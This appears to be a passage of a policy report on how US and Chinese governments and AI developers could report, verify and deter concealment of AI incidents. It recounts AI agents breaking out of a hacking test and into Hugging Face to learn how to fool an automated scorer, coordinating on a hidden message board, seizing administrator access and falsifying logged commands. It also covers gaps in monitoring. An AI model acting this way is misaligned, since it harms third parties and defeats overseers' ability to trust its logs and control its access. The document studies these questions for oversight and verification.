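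The timing of questions also affects how candid the answers are. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* describes how the European Commission asks only for the likely cause at first and leaves the root cause to the final report. Engineers can then report an intrusion on the first night without having to say whose mistake it was.

### What deters a company

A candid report states what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer points out that this information could be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident.

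Kupor said the task force would work with the Justice Department, the FTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission to enforce existing law, according to The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI safety*. Ferguson helps lead the body that wants the reports and also heads an agency that can sue the companies that send them. Legal experts quoted in the same article doubted whether product-liability and anti-hacking laws fit AI models, since legislators did not have such models in mind. That uncertainty could make a company's lawyers more cautious about reporting, because they cannot predict how a court would treat an admission.

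Companies may also worry about how investors would react. Anthropic filed for a public share offering in October 2026, and a report of a serious incident just before a sale of shares could cost the company far more than a fine. Publicly traded companies generally must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. They might therefore have to tell the public about it soon after telling the government, even if Beijing had received the details in confidence.

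Trade secrets matter especially for this channel because a company that expects its report to reach China will leave out anything that might help a Chinese rival. The American government will then learn less too. Companies could write each report in two parts, with a full account for their own government and a short one that officials may send abroad. Intelligence agencies already do something similar when they put a less secret summary below a "tear line" in a report.

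### Protecting those who report

CIRCIA, the 2022 US cyber reporting law, is one good model for confidentiality. Plaintiffs cannot use a company's mandatory report as evidence, or drafts written only to prepare it, but they can still seek the original logs and emails. The company therefore gains nothing by not reporting facts already in its records, and the victim still has a way to prove them.

Aviation goes further. Since 1976 NASA, which does not regulate airlines, has collected confidential reports from pilots and others and removed their names before sharing the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration will not fine a pilot or suspend a licence for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days and had no other violation in the previous five years. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from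 General-Purpose AI* (2026) discusses how reporting systems run by a regulator differ from those run by another agency. By analogy, developers might report more frankly to NIST than to a task force that includes the chairman of the FTC.

The ROOT CAUSE Act, a bill in Congress, would apply some of this thinking to investigations. It would create a board to find the causes of major cyber incidents, including those linked to AI, and nobody would face civil or criminal liability based on the board's findings, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*.

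One objection is that immunity protects careless companies from penalties. A developer that knew its test environment was unsafe could run the test anyway, report the resulting break-in within an hour and claim protection, leaving the victim to deal with the damage. Aviation's exclusion of accidents matters here because most of the serious AI cases of 2026 already had victims and would be closer to accidents than to near-misses.

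Legal protection should therefore cover the act of reporting and the text of the report, but not the conduct that led to the incident. A regulator could also reduce penalties for companies that report promptly and increase them for those that hide evidence, as a commentary in Independent Australia suggests. This would keep some pressure on companies to run safer tests.

*Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials at the November meeting discussed letting critical infrastructure providers report attacks "without fear of legal consequences". Those providers are mostly potential victims, and the article describes no similar relief for the developers whose agents cause the harm, although developers hold the information that another country would need.

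The existing protection for victims is a 2015 law that shields companies when they share information about cyber threats with one another or with the government. Its protections expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends them, and banks and utilities want an extension to 2035, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

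### The Frontier Model Forum

Developers also have a route that bypasses governments. In 2025 members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about risks to national security and public safety. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to the Future of Life Institute, they share three kinds of information:

- flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security;
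- threats involving unauthorised access to frontier models or manipulation of them;
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

The agreement would easily cover a stolen model or a new hacking technique. A control incident fits less well, because an agent leaving its test environment does not necessarily involve a flaw that an attacker can exploit, and nobody has gained unauthorised access to the model. The agreement might still cover the incident if the agent had shown a dangerous new ability. The institute found it unclear how the agreement is implemented and used, so outsiders cannot tell how often members warn one another.

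The agreement has no known Chinese signatory. Its members are also developers, but the victims in 2026 were mostly other organisations. A warning shared only among members would not have reached the Philadelphia police or Australia's Medicare portal.

### Could an American and a Chinese developer lawfully warn each other?

A short warning is probably lawful in both directions, but a detailed technical report might not be. No published legal analysis appears to cover this exact case, so these conclusions are based on more general rules.

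**Competition law** looks like the smallest obstacle. It forbids rivals from agreeing to fix prices or restrict output, and sharing a list of dangerous internet addresses does neither. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise competition concerns. The 2015 law added an explicit exemption, but it excludes "foreign powers", which include companies directed and controlled by a foreign government. An American lawyer would have to consider whether a particular Chinese developer fits that description. Two companies would face a much greater legal risk if they used their safety calls to agree on when to release their models.

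**American export controls** may restrict a warning, depending on what it contains and who receives it. Public information is generally exempt, so a company could publish its warning. The rules on hacking technology also make an exception for information exchanged to respond to a cyber incident. But the US government put the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai, on a trade blacklist in January 2025, so sending it controlled technology requires a licence. In 2019 an international forum of incident-response teams suspended the Chinese company Huawei because of similar American restrictions. Even people whose job is to exchange warnings may cut off a Chinese partner when they are unsure what the law allows.

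**Chinese data rules** could keep the most useful details of an incident from reaching the other side. Since 2021 China has barred people from sharing undisclosed software flaws with any foreign organisation except the product's maker. A Chinese developer could therefore tell OpenAI about an undisclosed flaw in OpenAI's own software, but not about one in Microsoft's. Companies also need official approval to give foreign police or courts data stored in China, or to export data that the state considers "important". A Chinese developer's lawyers would probably want to ask the authorities before sending any logs abroad.

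The governments could remove much of this doubt by publishing a short list of facts that companies may always send to a victim or another developer. The list could include the time of an intrusion, the addresses involved and the passwords to change. It would exclude unrepaired flaws and details of how a model works.

### The two routes compared

| | Through governments | Directly between organisations |
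|---|---|---|
| Speed | Slower, with about five handovers | Faster, with one or two |
| Reach | Potentially any network in the country | Organisations that the developer can identify and contact |
| Authority | Can say whether the state ordered the activity, and can direct public agencies | Can speak only for the company |
| Main weakness | Any office can delay or dilute the warning | The recipient may distrust it, and lawyers may block it |

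In the hospital case, the five handovers are from engineer to managers, company to agency, agency to decision-makers, Washington to Beijing, and Beijing to the hospital. If each took six hours, the warning would arrive after 30 hours, almost as long as OpenAI's agents took to start copying Hugging Face's private code. By contrast, the two companies traced the attack on the day they compared evidence.

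The direct route does not always work, however. By late July, Anthropic had managed to reach only two of the three organisations its models had broken into. A company may also misjudge who else is at risk, whereas a government can alert every hospital in a province.

The developer should use both routes at the same time, warning the victim and its own government without waiting for either to reply. Clayton said that the force had told Anthropic to help the organisations its models had affected, so the US government already expects developers to contact victims directly in some cases. It has not said whether this applies when the victim is in China.

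The hospital's staff would have good reason to think that an unexpected email from America telling them to change their passwords was a scam. A Chinese official who had received the government notice could tell them the email was genuine.

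## How could one side check a notice, or learn that none was sent?

A government that receives a notice can often confirm that the incident happened, because some of the evidence is on its own country's networks. Confirming that the incident is over is harder, since a foreign company controls the agent and may not know everything the agent left behind. If no notice comes and the incident never left the developer's own computers, the other government will probably hear of it only from a spy, an employee or a journalist. Researchers have proposed ways to check large AI projects, but most would miss a single stray agent.

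| Evidence | What it can show | Cost in secrecy | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The victim's own logs | What an intruder did on the victim's machines | Low, unless the victim has to share them | Yes, if the victim keeps good logs |
| Records of internet and cloud companies | Which machines connected, when, and how much data moved | Other customers' traffic, and what a government is able to watch | Yes |
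| National intelligence | Potentially anything, including a hidden incident | Acting on it can expose the source | Yes |
| Tamper-resistant records | Whether anyone has changed a log since a given time | Very low | The technique does, but no US-China arrangement for AI logs is known |
| Outside investigators | What an agent did and the reasons it wrote down | High, because they see unreleased models and internal systems | Yes, at a few American companies that invited them |
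| Monitoring of AI chips | Whether large-scale computing matches what a developer declared | High without special safeguards | Mostly not |

### Did it happen as described?

Victims can sometimes reconstruct an attack without the attacker's help. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company detected and analysed the July intrusion largely with its own AI tools. The company later reconstructed about 17,600 actions taken between 9 and 13 July, according to its account as quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Staff recovered the actions from logs that the agents had left on an outside code sandbox, then compared them with records from the company's own servers. They deciphered most of the encrypted material with open models, mainly GLM-5.2 from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

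A provincial hospital would not have the staff or logs to check whether an American notice was accurate, so Chinese officials might have to send specialists.

Hugging Face could not tell from its logs whose agents had attacked it until it and OpenAI compared evidence, including stolen credentials. Governments could use a similar comparison to test a notice. The recipient would withhold one or two details of the intrusion, such as a file name or the exact minute of a login, and ask the sender to supply them. A sender who got them right would almost certainly have the records of the agent responsible.

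But an intelligence service that had run the operation on purpose would pass the same test. Intent is much harder to prove than origin, as the United States found after its aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999 and killed three people. The Straits Times cites the bombing as a case in which American officials could not get through to Beijing. Even after they did, Beijing never accepted Washington's explanation that its planners had relied on an outdated map, though Washington later paid compensation.

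An AI agent may leave better evidence of its intent, because a model working on a long task usually writes out its reasoning as it goes. If that text shows the agent looking for a way to cheat in a test, the incident is less likely to have been a spying operation. But the developer holds the text, so the recipient would have to trust the copy it was given.

### Logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

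A developer can make later changes to its logs detectable with a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short code. Changing a single letter in the file gives a completely different code, and in practice nobody can find two files that share one. For each new log entry, the developer's software combines the entry with the code before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

The latest code therefore depends on every earlier entry. The developer could send that code to a neutral office each hour without revealing anything about its work. After an incident, it would give the log to the recipient, who would recalculate the codes. If anyone had altered an entry in the meantime, the codes would not match those held by the office. A slightly more complex version lets a developer disclose a few entries and prove that they belong to the original log without revealing the rest. Web browsers already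 use that version to check the certificates that identify websites.

In the Hugging Face case, the agents coordinated through a message board they improvised inside an OpenAI system. Hourly codes would have settled whether agents later altered its messages. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, but by 19 July agents had gained administrator control of the machines it ran on. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages but could not rule it out.

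In the same records, some agents had also found a way to make their logs show one command while they ran a different one. The hash codes would not have exposed these false entries, because a hash proves only that an entry has not changed since somebody recorded it.

### What investigators could establish at OpenAI

The investigation by Wijk and his colleagues is the best available example of outsiders checking a developer's account. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is Redwood Research's chief scientist. Both organisations published the report, but they investigated together, so it counts as a single source.

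The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They read a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

| Question | What they found | What they could not rule out |
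|---|---|---|
| Which models attacked? | About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol | A small contribution from other models |
| Did the agents work together? | About 1,200 used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack | More cooperation on outside services |
| Why did they attack? | Mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it | Mistakes or bias in AI-written summaries of the agents' reasoning |
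| Did they conceal their actions? | At least 96 transcripts contained falsified commands, all in small and obvious tests | Tampering skilful enough to leave no trace |

To check whether OpenAI had given them everything, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. If the transcripts behind 5 per cent of the messages were missing, the chance of tracing all 100 would be only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. From this and other checks, the investigators estimated that they had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. However, the sample came from OpenAI's own copy of the board, so the test could not detect a message that was missing from both that copy and the transcripts.

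Repeat visits also made the report fuller and more accurate. On the first two visits, the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI gave them a broader set of 1,196 transcripts, and they revised the report substantially.

OpenAI set most of the limits on the investigation. It chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions, which left out how far the security breach had gone, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its repairs were adequate. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the main model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted.

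OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. The investigators stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they said so. They also admitted that their worry that the report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future had influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

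One weakness was that the three investigators had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to read the transcripts. Sol made errors that they did not notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. They found no case of it lying, but were not confident that they would have caught one. A Chinese investigator would be very unlikely to accept an American model's summary of its own misconduct, so a joint inquiry would need time for people to read more of the evidence, or analysis by unrelated models from both countries.

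### Wider access, and access across a border

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms" and asked for access like that of the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes and can compel companies to hand over evidence.

Anthropic has since voluntarily taken some steps towards this. In September it engaged METR for an initial eight weeks to investigate break-ins by Anthropic's models. It promised METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allowed employees to share confidential information, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. In October, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that six METR staff had been given company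 computers, office space and much the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They may publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions for matters such as customer data and model design.

Wider access creates a security risk, because investigators who can see a developer's secrets become targets. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own that year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information, but a foreign intelligence service would now have good reason to attempt another attack.

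Beijing would probably not regard METR, an American organisation that works closely with American developers, as neutral. The two countries could instead share the investigation, as countries do after air crashes. Under an annex to the Chicago Convention, the country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation, and the country that built it may send a representative. When a Boeing 737 crashed in southern China in March 2022, American investigators travelled there, and the NTSB's laboratory in Washington helped download data from the cockpit voice recorder. In an AI case, China could lead on the damage to its hospital while an American team examined the developer's logs and answered agreed questions. The public may learn little from such an investigation, since China had still not published a final report three years after the 2022 crash.

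### Is it really over?

"Contained" can mean that the agent has lost access to the victim's systems, that it has stopped running, or that it has left nothing behind that would let it return. The victim can check for itself whether the agent has lost access. Hugging Face says it cut the agents off on 13 July, and the transcripts support this.

Only the operator can confirm that an agent has stopped. The investigators had not agreed to test OpenAI's statement that it had deactivated the research model. Agents went on to compromise more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, so the loss of access at Hugging Face did not mean that the wider incident had ended.

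Nobody can be certain that every trace of the intrusion is gone. Some of the agents had shared files through outside services, and an overlooked password or file could let a later agent continue their work. A hospital can easily reduce the risk by changing its passwords and watching for anyone who tries an old one. Each day without a sign of the intruder is then some evidence that it has gone. If a surviving agent had a 20 per cent chance of revealing itself on any given day, its chance of staying unnoticed for two weeks would be 0.8¹⁴, or about 4 per cent. This reasoning fails for an agent deliberately waiting, and for stolen model weights, since a thief can keep a copy for years without using it.

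A notice should state specific actions and observations instead of using the word "contained". For example, if it says "We revoked these passwords at 14:00 and have seen no activity since", the recipient can compare both facts with its own logs.

### Finding an incident that nobody reported

Companies do not always disclose what their agents have done. In September, Reuters reported that stray OpenAI agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and many other websites, which OpenAI had chosen not to disclose until then. Unlike that case, an incident confined to a developer's own computers would have no outside victims and no news agency taking an interest.

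A missing notice does not prove concealment. Anthropic's July review of its test runs was supposed to find every break-in by its models, but the company overlooked a set of runs. It found them in August, and they included a January intrusion by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anyone who had traced that intrusion to Anthropic during those roughly seven months could reasonably have accused the company of hiding it, even though the company did not know about it.

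Employees are the most promising source of information about internal incidents. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper that had not yet been formally peer reviewed, reports 287 named contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of speaking up about a violation, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.995²⁸⁷, or about 76 per cent. But far fewer people may know about an incident than about the training of a model, and with 20 people the chance drops to about 10 per cent.

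Baker and colleagues suggest showing employees some of the claims their employer has made to the other side, and giving them regular private meetings with the people who check them. Either government seems unlikely to allow this. A Chinese engineer who described a laboratory accident to American officials could face a spying charge. A weaker version might work within each country, where staff could tell a domestic inspector that their company's account was false. That would help Washington catch an American company that was misleading it, but it would not help Beijing find out whether Washington was misleading Beijing.

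Intelligence agencies can look for unreported incidents without the other side's permission, and the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from them. But an operation to find hidden accidents inside an AI laboratory would look like one to steal its models. A government that found an incident this way might also keep it secret to protect its source.

One side could still ask the other about a suspected incident. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not in force, would give a country 48 hours to answer another's request to clarify a suspicious event. An AI agreement could include a similar right, without requiring the questioner to explain what prompted the request. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement can define a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. Refusing to answer would then be a violation even if the questioner could not prove that an incident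 had occurred.

### What monitoring of AI chips would miss

Baker and colleagues describe six ways to check that countries are following rules on large-scale AI. Three rely on people, namely whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. The others rely on equipment:

- security features built into AI chips, which could record what the chips have run;
- devices that copy a sample of the data passing between chips;
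- sensors that measure signs of activity, such as power use.

These methods are meant for projects that use thousands of chips for months. An inspector would compare a developer's declarations with the readings and look for undeclared computing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in a hacking test that OpenAI itself had set up, so the readings might have matched an honest declaration even during the attack.

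Measurement error could also easily hide a stray agent. If sensors could account for a data centre's computing to within 2 per cent, the equivalent of up to 2,000 chips could go unaccounted for in a centre with 100,000. That error would be tolerable in a search for a secret training project, but many agents could run on that much computing.

A chip could sign a certificate that a particular model produced a particular text from a particular input. An investigator could then confirm that an agent's written reasoning was genuine, which would make an "it was an accident" notice easier to believe. A limited version already exists as open-source software. The full version depends on chips that a hostile owner cannot tamper with, and secure hardware has a poor record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a security module that had a high official certification. Replacing 4 million insecure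 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

External devices avoid some of these problems because manufacturers could add them to existing machines. Each government would fear that the other had hidden spying equipment inside, so both would need to inspect the designs and take random samples apart. An incident channel alone would hardly justify this work, but if the two countries ever installed the devices to verify limits on AI development, the channel could use the records.

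### When does silence pay?

Suppose that reporting an incident costs a government R, in embarrassment, lost secrets and awkward questions. Concealment costs nothing unless the other side finds out, in which case the penalty is P. If q is the chance of being found out, silence costs q × P on average, and reporting is worthwhile when

R < q × P, or q > R / P

With a reporting cost of 10 and a penalty of 40 for failing to report, the chance of discovery must exceed 25 per cent for reporting to be the better choice. It might be that high for an agent loose in a foreign hospital, but probably not for a model that evaded its monitors inside a laboratory.

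Several weak checks can add up. If the victim's logs, a whistleblower and an intelligence agency each had an independent 10 per cent chance of exposing an incident, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.9³, or 27 per cent, just above the threshold. The chances are unlikely to be fully independent, because a government that tries to hide an incident from one of these sources will probably try to hide it from all three.

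Reducing the burden of reporting may be easier than detecting more concealment. If confidentiality and a short form halved that burden to 5, a 12.5 per cent chance of discovery would be enough. The two governments could agree on both measures without installing sensors.

The penalty is the least certain part of the calculation, because no court would impose it. Most likely, the other side would treat the intrusion as deliberate and stop sending its own notices. A very harsh penalty could backfire, because officials who had already missed the deadline would have every reason to keep hiding the incident if reporting it late were punished as severely as being caught. But if a late notice carried no extra penalty, they could wait to see whether anyone found out. A government should therefore face some penalty for a late but voluntary notice, and that penalty should grow with the delay but always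 stay smaller than the penalty for being caught.

Governments do not always calculate this way. Soviet officials said nothing about Chernobyl even though the wind would carry the evidence abroad. The officials who decide may care more about their own careers than about their country's reputation, and a minister who expects to leave office within months may discount a penalty that comes later.

Fear of admitting fault discourages governments from reporting, perhaps more than it should. Under the rules on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a government is not normally responsible for a private company's conduct unless it directed, controlled or endorsed that conduct. It may still be at fault for failing to take reasonable care. A government that reports that "a company's agent entered your network" therefore admits less than its lawyers might fear.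 This should reassure the US government more than the Chinese government, since foreign governments often suspect that Chinese companies act on official instructions.

### Notices that mislead or probe

The most common misleading notice would probably be true but incomplete. A government could report one affected server when its developer had found six, or describe an agent as stopped when engineers had only lost track of it. The staged notices described earlier make this riskier for the sender, because each later message has to be consistent with the earlier ones and with what the victim has since learned.

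A more serious abuse would be to present a deliberate attack as an accident. Investigators could check whether the agent's targets fit its supposed task. Agents trying to cheat in a test had a reason to break into Hugging Face, where they hoped to find clues about the scoring. It would be much harder to explain why an agent supposedly processing invoices had copied only files about naval bases. A single incident proves little either way, but if a government's agents repeatedly broke into defence ministries, its claims that these were accidents would soon lose credibility.

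A notice could also be used to attack its recipient. The addresses it advised blocking might belong to a payment service, so that defenders would cut off their own banks. Recipients should look for an address in their own logs before blocking it, and should never run software or open attachments that arrive with a notice. Notices are safer when sent as plain text in fixed fields.

The easiest abuse to disguise is using the channel to gather intelligence. A sender could ask which hospitals use a certain type of server, supposedly to help protect them, or watch how quickly the recipient closed a connection. A recipient could keep asking technical questions about an unreleased American model on the pretext of defending against it. The rules could require only an acknowledgement from the recipient and limit follow-up questions to what defenders need to find and remove the agent. Each side could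 still learn something from the other's reactions, but defenders reveal some of the same things whenever they respond to an ordinary cyberattack.

### Is an unverified warning worth having?

Sceptics doubt that two rivals will use a channel honestly when they can check so little. American agencies accused Chinese firms of distillation, the copying of American models' output, and said that Beijing probably knew about it. Officials who believe that will not readily give Beijing details of an AI company's security failure. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, told The Straits Times that the substance would come only after the two sides trusted each other. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School in Singapore thought that a notification mechanism would be easy to achieve but questioned whether the two countries would use it effectively. He expected it to do little to reduce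 competition. McGuire went further. In remarks that VOA reported, he suggested that the September summit's limited results might already be close to the most that the relationship would allow.

These are strong reasons to expect few notices about stolen weights or dangerous internal tests. They are weaker reasons to expect few warnings about an escaped agent, because the recipient can benefit from such a warning without trusting the sender. Suppose taking a protective step means losing c, but would prevent a loss of L if the warning is true. The step is worth taking when the chance that the warning is true exceeds c / L.

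| Advice in the notice | Cost to the hospital | Loss if the warning is true and ignored | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block two addresses and change administrators' passwords | $5,000 | $1 million | 0.5% |
| Shut down the whole network for a day | $600,000 | $1 million | 60% |

The hospital should take the first step even if its managers think the Americans are almost certainly lying. They can also search the hospital's logs for the two addresses, which takes little effort and may show within an hour whether the warning is genuine. This illustrates Sun Chenghao's argument that a mechanism needs shared vulnerabilities more than strategic trust. Senders should therefore put the easiest useful step first.

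The same reasoning does not apply to a message meant to reassure, such as "Nobody ordered this," which is useful only if the recipient believes it. A mistake could do great harm if the agent is inside a military network. Timing can make such a message more believable. A spy service would rarely tell its victim how to find and remove an agent that was still collecting secrets, so a notice that is sent while the agent is active and includes the traces needed to remove it is some evidence of good faith. A service might give up one agent to protect another, but it would lose an agent each time it did this. An explanation that comes only after the victim has found the agent deserves less belief, because the sender gives up much less by offering it.
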